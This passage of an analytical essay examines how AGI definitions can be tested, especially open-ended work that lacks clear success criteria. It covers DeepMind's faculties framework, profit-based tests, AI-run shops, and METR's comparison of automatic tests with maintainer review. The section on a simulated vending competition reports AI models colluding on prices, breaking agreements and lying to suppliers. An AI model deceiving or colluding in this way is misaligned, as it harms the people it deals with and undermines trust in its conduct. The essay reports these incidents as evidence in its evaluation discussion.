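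Of Morris and colleagues' principles, ecological validity most directly supports including open-ended work. Under this principle, test tasks should match what people value in the real world, including things with social or artistic value. Morris and colleagues accept that this may mean giving up measures that are easy to automate, and they expect a good benchmark to include open-ended tasks that need "qualitative evaluation".

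Morris and colleagues don't say who would do the evaluating, and their percentiles make it a demanding job. To place a machine's market strategy at the 50th percentile, judges would need strategies from a sample of skilled strategists and would have to rank them all. Morris and colleagues also don't list the tasks or say whether any are compulsory. They expect the share that a system must pass to be very high but below 100%, although their definition of each level says only "most". Their "living benchmark" would let testers keep adding tasks. Google DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), describes the levels as a first step and proposes a taxonomy of mental abilities.

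In Ng's Turing-AGI Test, a human judge designs a work trial lasting several days for a computer or a skilled professional. Both get internet access, a browser and video calls. For example, the candidate might train as a call centre operator and then take calls, with feedback throughout. A computer passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Developers don't see the trial in advance, so they can't tune a model to it, as Ng thinks they do, at least indirectly, with published tests.

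Ng presumably wants the judge to decide the result as well, but he doesn't say so. He also doesn't specify how many trials a system must pass, which occupations they should cover, or whether the judge may know which candidate is the machine. Success in a call centre is weak evidence that a system can do legal work, and different judges could set the same system easier or harder trials. A definition based on this test would need rules for choosing judges and jobs. A few days is also too short to judge work whose quality only shows later.

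The software engineer Steve Newman had already considered trial projects in *Beyond the Turing Test* (2023) and saw that they are hard to grade. The grader of a large program has to judge whether it is efficient, elegant and easy to maintain, as well as whether it is correct. Newman also couldn't see how to design a self-contained project for jobs that consist mostly of dealing with customers or co-workers. Ng's live calls partly solve this problem for customers, but not for a manager whose work depends on knowing the same people for years.

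### The coverage argument

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the tasks a definition covers have clear success criteria. A system that passes 95% of those tasks has succeeded at 28.5% of everything the definition covers (0.30 × 0.95). The other 70% of tasks could add between 0 and 70 percentage points, so until someone tests the system on them, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 28.5% to 98.5%.

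Whether that is enough for AGI depends on the threshold. The Charter and Morris and colleagues use "most", while the definition Todd quotes from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton uses "nearly all". In the table, "most" means more than 50% and "nearly all" means at least 90%.

| Success on the open-ended 70% | Overall success | "Most" (over 50%)? | "Nearly all" (at least 90%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
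| 0% | 28.5% | No | No |
| 30% | 49.5% | No | No |
| 50% | 63.5% | Yes | No |
| 90% | 91.5% | Yes | Yes |
| 100% | 98.5% | Yes | Yes |

The system needs to pass about 31% of the open-ended tasks to reach "most" and about 88% to reach "nearly all". Its excellent score on the clear tasks is the same in every row.

In general, if c is the share of tasks with clear criteria and p is the system's success rate on them, its overall success S lies in the range

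$$cp \le S \le cp + (1 - c)$$

The width of this range is 1 − c, the share of open-ended tasks, so raising p, the score on the clear tasks, doesn't narrow it. An increase in p from 95% to 100% moves both ends of the range up by 1.5 points and leaves it 70 points wide.

The formula also weakens the argument that clear criteria can at least rule AGI out. A system that failed every clear task could still reach 70% overall, which counts as "most". The argument is stronger for a threshold of "nearly all", because a system that passed fewer than two-thirds of the clear tasks could not reach 90%.

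The argument depends heavily on the assumption that only 30% of tasks have clear criteria. If 60% did, a 95% success rate on them would alone give 57% overall, and the system would reach "most" without anyone judging its open-ended work. People who want to count only clear-criteria tasks could reasonably ask their opponents to show that the real share is small.

They could also object that hardly anyone expects a system that passes 95% of the clear tasks to fail all the open-ended ones. This is fair, because the range includes every arithmetically possible result, however unlikely. Evidence that systems that do well on clear tasks also tend to do well on open-ended ones would narrow the range, but to get that evidence, someone has to test and judge at least some open-ended work.

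### The selection argument

Benchmark designers tend to pick tasks that are easy to score, so benchmarks are a biased sample of the things people do. This bias adds to the coverage problem, which would exist even if designers picked clear-criteria tasks at random. Newman makes this point in *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, an essay from early 2025, where he says the tests aren't wrong but only measure what is easy to measure. He also complains that people predict AI will soon do everything humans can do, though nobody in AI has bothered to describe what that is.

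One of Newman's examples is planning a child's summer. A parent has to find out what the child likes, check which camps have places, and fit the dates around friends, relatives and other carers. The parent has to satisfy hundreds of constraints and decide, over a series of conversations, what to ask and when to ask again. Newman expected the models of the time to struggle with this. Newer models may do better, but his criticism was of the benchmarks. After talking to people from AI labs, universities and companies, he knew of none that required judgement, insightful writing or continuous learning.

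Training adds a second bias. Newman notes that developers find it easiest to train AI on tasks where success is easy to measure, so models get the most practice on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. Benchmark scores can therefore overstate the models' general ability.

Programming shows both effects. An article on The Living Library says AI succeeded in software because code is testable and rules-based, and because a vast amount of training material was publicly available. In many other workplaces, the knowledge a model would need is in employees' heads. The article compares this with factories more than a century ago, when Frederick Taylor sent managers onto the shop floor with stopwatches to record how workers did each job. Recording office workers would be harder. According to Reboot's *Automation's appetite for human traces*, anyone who records experts at work also has to infer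 the judgement behind each action.

More tests of the same kind don't remove the bias, just as a pollster who only rings people at home on weekday afternoons doesn't get a representative sample by making more calls. But selection doesn't necessarily make benchmark scores too flattering, because designers also choose tasks that current models find difficult. Lee describes how companies stopped reporting scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, once their models scored around 90%. Researchers developed harder tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best model at launch scored 13.4%. A low score on such a test may make a model look worse than it would at ordinary office work.

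Newman's essay opens with a remark by Jack Morris that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan him a weekend in Boston. Unlike a formal proof, which a program can check step by step, the weekend has no test of success other than Morris's own opinion of it.

Lee thinks the gap between what we can measure and what we care about will grow as AI takes on longer tasks. His main example is METR, a research organisation that rates models by how long their tasks take human programmers. In April 2026 its hardest tasks took people about 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of them, so METR could only estimate that the model's limit was probably between 5 and 66 hours. Harder tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so having one person complete a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to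 leave their jobs to do it.

More money could solve those problems, but it wouldn't make the results of long projects easier to judge. A one-hour task at work often comes with a settled goal because a manager has already divided the project into parts. A two-month project includes choosing the goal, persuading other people to help and changing the plan when something goes wrong. All of that affects whether the project succeeds, and, as Lee points out, we struggle to judge how well human workers do it. Length alone doesn't make a project hard to judge. A mathematician may spend years on a proof that a computer can check step by step once it is written in Lean, but few office projects produce anything so easy to check.

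### Assessing a list of work that keeps growing

Some critics think nobody can test a system on "most valuable work", because the list of such work is endless and keeps changing. Morris and colleagues agree that nobody could list every task a sufficiently general system could do. Hernández-Orallo adds that where AI has had a large effect, people have moved on to new tasks, such as setting goals for AI systems and monitoring them. If people always move to work machines can't yet do, a system that could do most of the paid work of 2018 might never be able to do most of the paid work of its own time.

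A machine could meet the "most" threshold in OpenAI's definition of AGI by doing one very common kind of work. *AGI Defined*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, jokes that the definition would have described the internal combustion engine in the early 1900s, when agriculture accounted for 70% of the world's work. An engine would fail the requirement that AGI be "highly autonomous", because it needs a driver. But a good definition should also require success across many occupations.

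The simplest way to deal with a changing list is to fix a date, for example by asking whether a system could do most of the work people did for pay in 2025. Nilsson saw part of this problem. According to MIRI, he first asked whether machines could perform the jobs people ordinarily do. He later clarified that the test was whether we could automate those jobs, even if nobody did, partly because many of them would disappear, as making buggy whips had.

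Testers can handle a long list of tasks by using a random sample. Suppose they draw 400 tasks and the system succeeds at 63.5% of them. The usual 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way, whether the full list contains a hundred thousand tasks or a hundred million. This is enough to show that the system can do most of the tasks but falls well short of doing all of them. The margin covers only sampling error, so mistakes by the judges would add to the uncertainty.

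The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* describes a small project along these lines, in which experts rated how well AI and robots could perform 13 tasks from six occupations. The tasks were too few and too deliberately varied to represent all work, and the ratings were opinions rather than test results. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects, go further by having AI systems do the work and people judge the results.

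A random sample still needs a list to draw from, and Newman complains that nobody has made a good one. Nilsson's list gives job titles, such as marriage counsellor, but not the tasks each job involves. More detailed lists include only tasks that someone thought to write down, so they are more likely to include "prepares the monthly accounts" than "notices that a colleague is about to resign". Testers could instead ask randomly chosen workers what they are doing at random moments. That would catch more of the unrecorded work, but the testers would then have to turn each moment into a task that a machine could attempt. This would be fairly easy for work on a spreadsheet, but not for a conversation between long-time colleagues.

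## Definitions that try to avoid the choice

Anyone who defines AGI by the work it can do has to list that work and find judges for much of it. Some researchers try to avoid the list by testing the mental abilities people use in all kinds of work, measuring how fast a system learns, or giving it money and seeing how much it makes. Others would drop the term AGI and name narrower milestones.

### Testing abilities instead of work

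Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. DeepMind's researchers expect that a system seriously weak in any of these faculties would fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

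The test has three stages. First, the system attempts a wide range of tasks for each faculty. Testers keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on them, and an outside body checks the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of those people that the system outperforms on each faculty.

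The result is a profile of ten percentiles, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues add their ten abilities up to a single score. A system might outperform 95% of people at reasoning and only 20% at social cognition, which an average would hide. DeepMind's researchers think a system above the human median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations. They would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions even about a system at the 99th percentile on all ten, and they don't name a profile that would count as AGI.

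Comparing a system with people still requires a way to score both. This is easy for most reasoning tasks because they can have an answer key. Social cognition includes working out what other people think and want, which can also be tested with questions that have a correct answer, such as where Anna will first look for her keys if someone moves them while she is out of the room. But it also includes cooperation, persuasion and negotiation. A program can record the price a system gets for a used car, but not whether the buyer felt cheated and would refuse to deal with it again. Testers could ask the buyers, but the score would then depend on the buyers' judgment. For questions about good manners, testers could treat the most common human answer as correct, but anyone who understood the situation better than most people would lose points.

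The framework leaves such details to whoever builds the tests. DeepMind's researchers say existing benchmarks have large gaps in social cognition, metacognition, attention and learning, and that they are working with academics to fill those gaps.

The researchers left creativity out of the framework's ten faculties. People often define creative work as both novel and good, and the researchers consider quality "highly subjective", especially when the work has entirely new features. They would instead test related abilities, such as generating a wide variety of ideas. A system that produced 200 varied but useless business ideas might do well on such a test. Here the researchers do choose clear criteria over judgement, because they exclude something people value on the grounds that nobody can score it objectively. Yet their problem-solving faculty includes coming up with new scientific hypotheses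 and experiments, which is hard to score for much the same reason.

The framework also depends on a link between the faculties and real work. DeepMind's researchers say nobody has yet established this link empirically, and that ability tests can't replace trials of a system in the job it will do. To find out whether a high score in social cognition predicts good management, someone has to measure good management, which still means judging open-ended work.

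Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, thinks researchers should test that work directly. He argues that artificial tasks based on intuitions about intelligence have a poor record, because AI systems keep passing them without being able to do a whole human job. One of his proposals uses the paper that introduced Bitcoin. Developers would train a system only on material that predates the paper, give it the earlier research and see whether it could produce an equivalent solution. A harder version would name only the general field and leave the system to find a problem worth solving.

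The cut-off date means the system can't have memorised the answer. Experts would still have to judge whether its digital currency was as good as Bitcoin, because a good design might look nothing like Bitcoin's.

### Measuring how fast a system learns

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that human intelligence isn't general. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and their intelligence feels general to them because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because a computer can easily beat him.

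Elon Musk and DeepMind's CEO, Demis Hassabis, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

They require a definition of AGI to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and they find a fault in every definition they list.

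| Definition | Fault | Reason they give |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Inconsistent | Human cognition isn't general |
| OpenAI's Charter definition, credited to Morris and colleagues | Inconsistent | Economically valuable work is only a subset of tasks |
| Hassabis: pretty much any cognitive task that people can do | Inconsistent | It leaves out physical tasks and anything people can't do |
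| Chollet: efficiency at acquiring skills | Inconsistent | Chollet himself calls human cognition general only in a limited sense |
| Morris and colleagues: broad generality and high performance | Not feasible | Finite resources can't produce it without learning on the job |
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible | No finite system could do well in every computable environment |
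| OpenAI's Charter definition, credited to OpenAI | Not assessable | The list of tasks to test keeps growing |

OpenAI's definition appears twice, with a different fault each time, and is once attributed to researchers who had criticised it. The four charges of inconsistency are mostly about the word "general", and a definition of "human-level AI" would avoid most of them. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that words matter when a field is choosing its goal. The charge against Legg and Hutter is even weaker, because their formula ranks agents and doesn't require any of them to succeed everywhere. Only the last charge concerns open-ended work, and a random sample from a dated list of tasks would answer much of it.

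Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. This is attractive because testers would no longer need to check an endless list of skills one by one. Employers also care about how quickly people learn, since new employees rarely know the whole job on their first day.

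But to measure how long a system takes to learn, someone has to decide when it has finished. For example, a panel of experts might mark the work of two systems as they practise writing market strategies.

| | Practice until experts approve 70% of its strategies | Practice until experts approve 90% |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 hours | 200 hours |
| System B | 40 hours | 80 hours |

If 70% approval counts as having learned the task, A learns four times as fast as B, but if the standard is 90%, B learns two and a half times as fast as A. More lenient experts would change all four numbers. The only threshold Goldfeder and colleagues set is that the system must "exceed humans", and they don't specify which humans or who compares the work. ARC-AGI-3 can measure learning by counting actions because each of its games has a winning state.

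Open-ended work also limits how fast anyone can learn from experience, because a strategy might take a year to succeed or fail. A system's developers could train it on experts' opinions in the meantime, but that would teach it to please the experts.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, includes the finishing line in a formal definition. An adaptive agent has to satisfy

$$P_{\tau \sim \mu}\left(\Pi(\tau, A^{(N)}; B) \ge \theta\right) \ge 1 - \delta$$

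- τ is a task, and μ is the distribution it comes from, which determines how often each kind of task turns up.
- A with the superscript N is the agent after N rounds of learning on that task.
- Π is the agent's score, and B is its budget of time, computing and other resources.
- θ is the score that counts as competent.
- δ is the share of tasks on which the agent may fall short.

With N = 50, θ = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, for example, the agent must score at least 0.8 on at least 90% of tasks after 50 rounds of learning. Checking this requires a score for every task. Majumdar assumes that each task comes with one, but for a market strategy, someone has to supply the score.

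Somebody also has to choose the tasks. Majumdar relies on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all learning methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. One method can be better than another only on a limited range of problems, so "general learning" means nothing until someone specifies the range. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the same theorems. Among tasks beyond human ability, they count only those with "utility", but they leave others to decide whether that means economic value, social agreement or something else.

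Even a small change to the range of tasks can change whether an agent qualifies. Suppose the definition allows an agent to fail 5% of tasks, and it currently fails 4%. Shifting about 1.1% of the weight to tasks it fails would disqualify it. Majumdar claims that arbitrarily small changes can disqualify any agent with a weakness, but his proof covers only shifts larger than the permitted failure rate. An agent that failed almost nothing in the original range would still qualify after a very small change, but adding management to the list would be a larger change than that.

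### Letting profit decide

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI, proposed a "modern Turing test" in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*. As Fortune (2023) describes it, an AI receives $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million by inventing a product, planning an online business, finding a manufacturer and putting the product on sale. Suleyman connected the test to what he calls "artificial capable intelligence" and predicted that AI would create and sell products by itself within two years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he still used the test, now with the requirement that the AI make the money legally, and saw this kind of intelligence as a milestone on the way to AGI.

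The test gives open-ended work a clear criterion, but a bank balance can grow for many reasons. Hackaday (2023) objected that a spreadsheet script that picked mutual funds could pass, given enough time. At a return of 7% a year, the script would need about 34 years. A deadline would rule this out. Requiring an original product would too, but someone would then have to decide whether the product is original. Hackaday also pointed out that most people would fail the test, so a system could match the average person at everything and still not pass.

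Luck is a bigger problem. Suppose a developer gives $100,000 to each of 20 copies of a system, and each copy stakes it all on a fair bet that pays ten times the stake. Each copy has a one in ten chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 88%, even if none has any business skill. To tell skill from luck, evaluators would need to see every attempt, and 20 attempts would cost $2 million.

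A simulation makes repeated attempts much cheaper. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark in which an AI agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to take advantage of it. Deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs, which created the benchmark, estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, a figure it calculated rather than measured with human players.

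Averaging reduces the effect of luck, but the score still covers only money. In a summer 2026 version, three models ran competing vending machines and could email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 won with an average balance of $11,182. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it also broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers.

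A real company might later lose suppliers or face lawsuits because of that behaviour. Some of the broken agreements were price-fixing deals, which competition law generally forbids businesses to make, so it isn't obvious which part of the behaviour was wrong. The designers could subtract money for each lie or broken promise, but they would have to decide how much to subtract.

### A shop with an AI manager

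Andon Labs has also tried this with real businesses. By August 2025 it had put seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, and let AI agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that no agent made a meaningful profit, even though people regularly stepped in to help.

In April 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) explains that Luna chooses the products and prices, and that it interviewed and hired the staff. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna's goal is to make a profit. Luna predicted it would do so within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

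Luna had a budget of $100,000, the rent was $7,500 a month, and the shop had lost about $13,000, according to early figures in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The shop was still losing money in mid-September, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

By its own criterion, then, Luna hadn't succeeded. It is harder to tell how much of this was Luna's fault. It made mistakes, such as ordering too many kinds of scented candle and scheduling too few staff for the weekend rush. But it estimated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even, and the rent alone comes to about $250 a day under a three-year lease that Andon Labs signed. If the rent were half as much, the shop would break even at about $375 a day with the same decisions.

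The shop's fame distorts the result in the other direction, because an ordinary gift shop with the same candles wouldn't get national press coverage. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post written for the shop's website 13 days after it opened, Luna said that novelty brought people in once but that quality had to bring them back. The kind of business matters too, since Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs' agents do better with simpler businesses.

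The result also can't be attributed to one system. Andon Labs employs people to do the physical work and handles personnel matters. It also plans to replace the underlying model as better ones appear, according to KTVU. If the shop becomes profitable in its third year, that may be due to a model that didn't exist when it opened, or to the people who helped.

Profit also misses much of what makes a good manager. In August 2026 Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written and needed a reminder. Many managers would have dismissed the employee, and the decision may have saved money. Judging whether Luna treated the employee fairly requires knowing what the staff had been told and how Luna had handled the earlier absences.

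Reading an AI agent's records can show what went wrong when its financial accounts can't. When Anthropic let an agent run a small shop in its office, the agent charged $3 for a Coke Zero that employees could get free from the fridge next to it. It also gave away a tungsten cube and let people talk it into discounts. A profit figure would show these mistakes only as lower profit, the same way it would show a rise in wholesale prices. Someone had to read the messages to see that the agent was bad at saying no. The $100 billion profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on has the same weakness.

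### Replacing AGI with named milestones

Todd would rather people stopped arguing about AGI and named the ability they mean. He cites the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, as an example to follow. Its first milestone is the "automated coder", an AI that can do all the coding at a company trying to build AGI, replacing the company's entire software engineering staff.

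This is an improvement on "most economically valuable work". It specifies one kind of job in one kind of organisation, and the company's researchers can readily judge the software because they use it every day. It also focuses on automated coding, which Todd regards as a step towards automating AI research itself. That could speed up progress before AI can do most other jobs.

Besides making tests pass, software engineers work out what a researcher needs from a vague request, choose between designs and decide which faults can wait. A high score on coding problems therefore wouldn't show that a system had reached the milestone. The share of a company's code that AI writes wouldn't show it either, since the remaining few per cent might be essential.

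The most direct test would be for a company to give all its engineers three months' leave and see whether its research continued at the same pace. This criterion is fairly clear, but many AI researchers write code themselves, so the company would have to decide in advance who counted as an engineer and stop everyone else from quietly filling in. It would also have to choose a measure of pace. Finished experiments are easy to count, but a team can finish more by choosing easier ones. The test could also miss badly designed software, which may work well for three months and then cause trouble for years.

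A company might never run this experiment, even with a system that could pass it. Managers could keep their engineers out of caution or to have people check the AI's work. They could also dismiss engineers to save money before the AI was ready. Whether a company lays off its engineers is therefore poor evidence of whether its AI meets the definition. With "can" in the definition, outsiders have to guess what would happen if the engineers left.

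For the automation of AI research, Todd suggests asking whether progress would slow more if the company stopped using the AI or if it dismissed all the human researchers. The same test works for coding, and it doesn't require the AI to do every task. But it sets a lower standard than replacing the entire staff. If losing the AI would halve the pace and losing the engineers would cut it by a third, the AI would pass the test even though the engineers still made a large difference. Applying the test also means estimating the effects of two changes that the company will probably avoid.

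The later milestones on the AI Futures list are harder to check. One is a system whose lead over the best human researcher at the top AGI company is twice that person's lead over the median researcher. Checking whether one gap is twice another requires a scale of research ability with equal units, and nobody has one for choosing good research questions. Another milestone is an AI at least as good as top human experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks". Checking that requires deciding whether the tasks include managing people and writing market strategies, and who will judge the results.

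## Whether success on tasks with clear criteria predicts success on open-ended work

If a system's score on tasks with clear criteria showed how well it would write market strategies, nobody would need to judge the strategies themselves. A definition of AGI that counted only clear-criteria tasks would then be an easier-to-test substitute for a wider one. If success doesn't carry over, a system could meet the narrower definition while remaining poor at much of the work people do for pay.

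Scores on tasks with clear criteria can predict which systems are better at open-ended work without predicting how well they do it. Suppose every system does exactly half as well at open-ended work as on clear-criteria tasks. The scores then rank systems perfectly, which is enough for a customer choosing between two. But a system that passes 95% of the clear tasks passes only 47.5% of the open-ended ones, so anyone who reads the 95% as a measure of all its work will declare AGI too early. Testers could correct for this if the ratio stayed the same, but not if it differed from model to model or changed as models improved.

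### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The way developers train models gives a reason to expect a gap. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, they start with a language model that has already learned to write by predicting text. They collect problems that a program can mark, such as equations with known answers or coding tasks with tests, and repeat a short loop many times:

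1. The model writes several attempts at one problem.
2. A program marks each attempt, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The training algorithm compares each mark with the average for that problem.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that above-average attempts become more likely and below-average ones less likely.

In a common version, the size of the adjustment depends on

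$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

where r with the subscript i is the mark for attempt i and r with a bar is the average mark. If two of eight attempts at a coding task pass the tests, the average is 0.25. Each passing attempt gets +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem, and the training simply strengthens whatever it did in the two attempts that worked. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

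In one form of reinforcement learning, a program scores every attempt the AI system makes, but no program can score a market strategy. Even in coding, the score covers only what the tests check, so a well-documented solution and an undocumented one get the same reward if both pass. METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 gives this training method as a reason to expect AI systems to do better on tasks that a program can score.

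Some of what a model learns from training on tasks with clear criteria should carry over to open-ended work. A model uses the same parameters for every task, so a habit that raises its maths scores, such as checking a result before moving on, may also help it write a strategy. Measuring how much carries over requires testing the model on both kinds of work.

### METR's time horizon and the 16 messiness factors

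METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of progress on tasks with clear success criteria. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). They combined three sets of mostly software tasks and timed people on them. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the shortest tasks were single steps that take a developer between 1 and 30 seconds, while experts had eight hours for tasks in the hardest set.

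Models then attempted the same tasks, and the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

- t is the time a skilled person needs for the task.
- h is the model's time horizon.
- β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

When a task's length t equals the model's horizon h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6 would complete 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

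A program scored all of these tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the researchers' own list of five ways their tasks differ from real ones. Automatic scoring comes first, because it tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduce the need for value judgements. The tasks also involved no other agents to work with or compete against, few limits on resources and little punishment for mistakes. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the measure about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

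To find out how much these differences matter, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 factors that make real work messy, such as whether the situation changes during the task and whether a mistake is irreversible. Models did worse on the messier tasks than task length alone predicted. But when the researchers split the tasks into a messier and a tidier half, success had risen at a similar rate in both.

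The similar rates are evidence against the idea that progress is confined to tidy problems. They are much weaker evidence about open-ended work, because a program scored the messy half too. No task had more than 8 of the 16 factors, while Kwa and colleagues thought writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. A market strategy is also well outside the range they tested.

In July 2025 METR compared models' time horizons across different kinds of benchmark and found that they differed by a factor of more than 100. Models had horizons of about an hour or more on many coding and reasoning tests but only about two minutes on operating a computer through its screen, possibly because their tools were poor. These benchmarks all had clear success criteria. Since success doesn't carry over evenly even among such tasks, it is risky to assume that it carries over to open-ended work. More recent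 horizons are harder to interpret, and METR published three different ones for GPT-5.6 Sol alone.

### Code that passes its tests

METR has also tested the effect of scoring more directly, by having both a program and a person judge the same work. The August 2025 study used 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two large open-source software projects. The issues had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, attempted them without seeing the original developers' tests.

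The model passed all the tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR staff then reviewed 15 submissions by hand, each for a different issue, and found none that the projects could have merged (added to their code) without substantial extra work. Only four of the 15 had passed the original tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, and one still got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair these four, about a third of the time the original work took.

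Four submissions are a very small sample. Even if half of all test-passing submissions were good enough to merge, four would all fail about once in 16 times. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the code, and the two projects have stricter standards than most. Although none of the four was good enough to merge, an employer might still be glad of code that needs 26 minutes of repair instead of more than an hour of original work, provided that finding the faults doesn't take up the time saved.

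METR's second study, published in March 2026, was larger and better designed. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects, scored by automated tests. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of those projects. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, mixed with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without being told who or what had written each one.

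The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, even though the projects had merged all 47. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68% to adjust for the maintainers' strictness and inconsistency. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score was 34/68, or 50%. The automatic scores needed no adjustment because all the human-written changes had passed the tests.

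After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic scores, compared with 34.9 points before it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests in just under 58% of attempts, while the maintainers accepted just under 23%, or just over 33% after the adjustment. METR assumed that the maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. In a small check, the maintainers accepted such a change for only one of 27 issues.

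Dividing by 68% makes sense if maintainers are equally likely to reject a good change whoever wrote it, and never accept a bad one. Assuming the second condition probably makes the models' scores too high. If maintainers mistakenly accept one bad change in ten, an acceptance rate of 34% means that about 41% of a model's changes were good, not 50%. The 68% baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. Its 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the adjusted score for a model with 34% accepted could be from 42% to 62%. Most of this uncertainty is too small to close the gap. METR got a similar result when it counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

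Some rejections concerned style or the project's conventions. In other cases, the change passed the tests but broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the problem. METR also estimated two time horizons for each model, one from each kind of verdict.

| Model | Time horizon by automatic tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
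| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' decisions. METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. If more models showed the same pattern, scores on tasks with clear criteria would not predict even how models rank on open-ended work. But the benchmark's tasks cover too narrow a range of lengths to estimate these time horizons precisely, and METR regards only the large overall gap between the test-based and maintainer-based results as robust.

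Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is 50 minutes when judged by tests and 8 minutes when judged by maintainers, a gap of about 2.6 doublings. If both horizons doubled every six months, the one based on maintainers' verdicts would reach any given level about 16 months after the one based on tests. Under a definition based on clear criteria, AGI would then be declared too early by a predictable amount, which is a fairly harmless error.

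METR's evidence is too weak to show whether the gap between the maintainers' scores and the automatic ones is growing, shrinking or constant. The maintainers' scores rose more slowly, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference could easily be chance. It fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the automatic ones.

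METR also doesn't claim that the models can't satisfy a maintainer. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from autumn 2025, and later models may do better.

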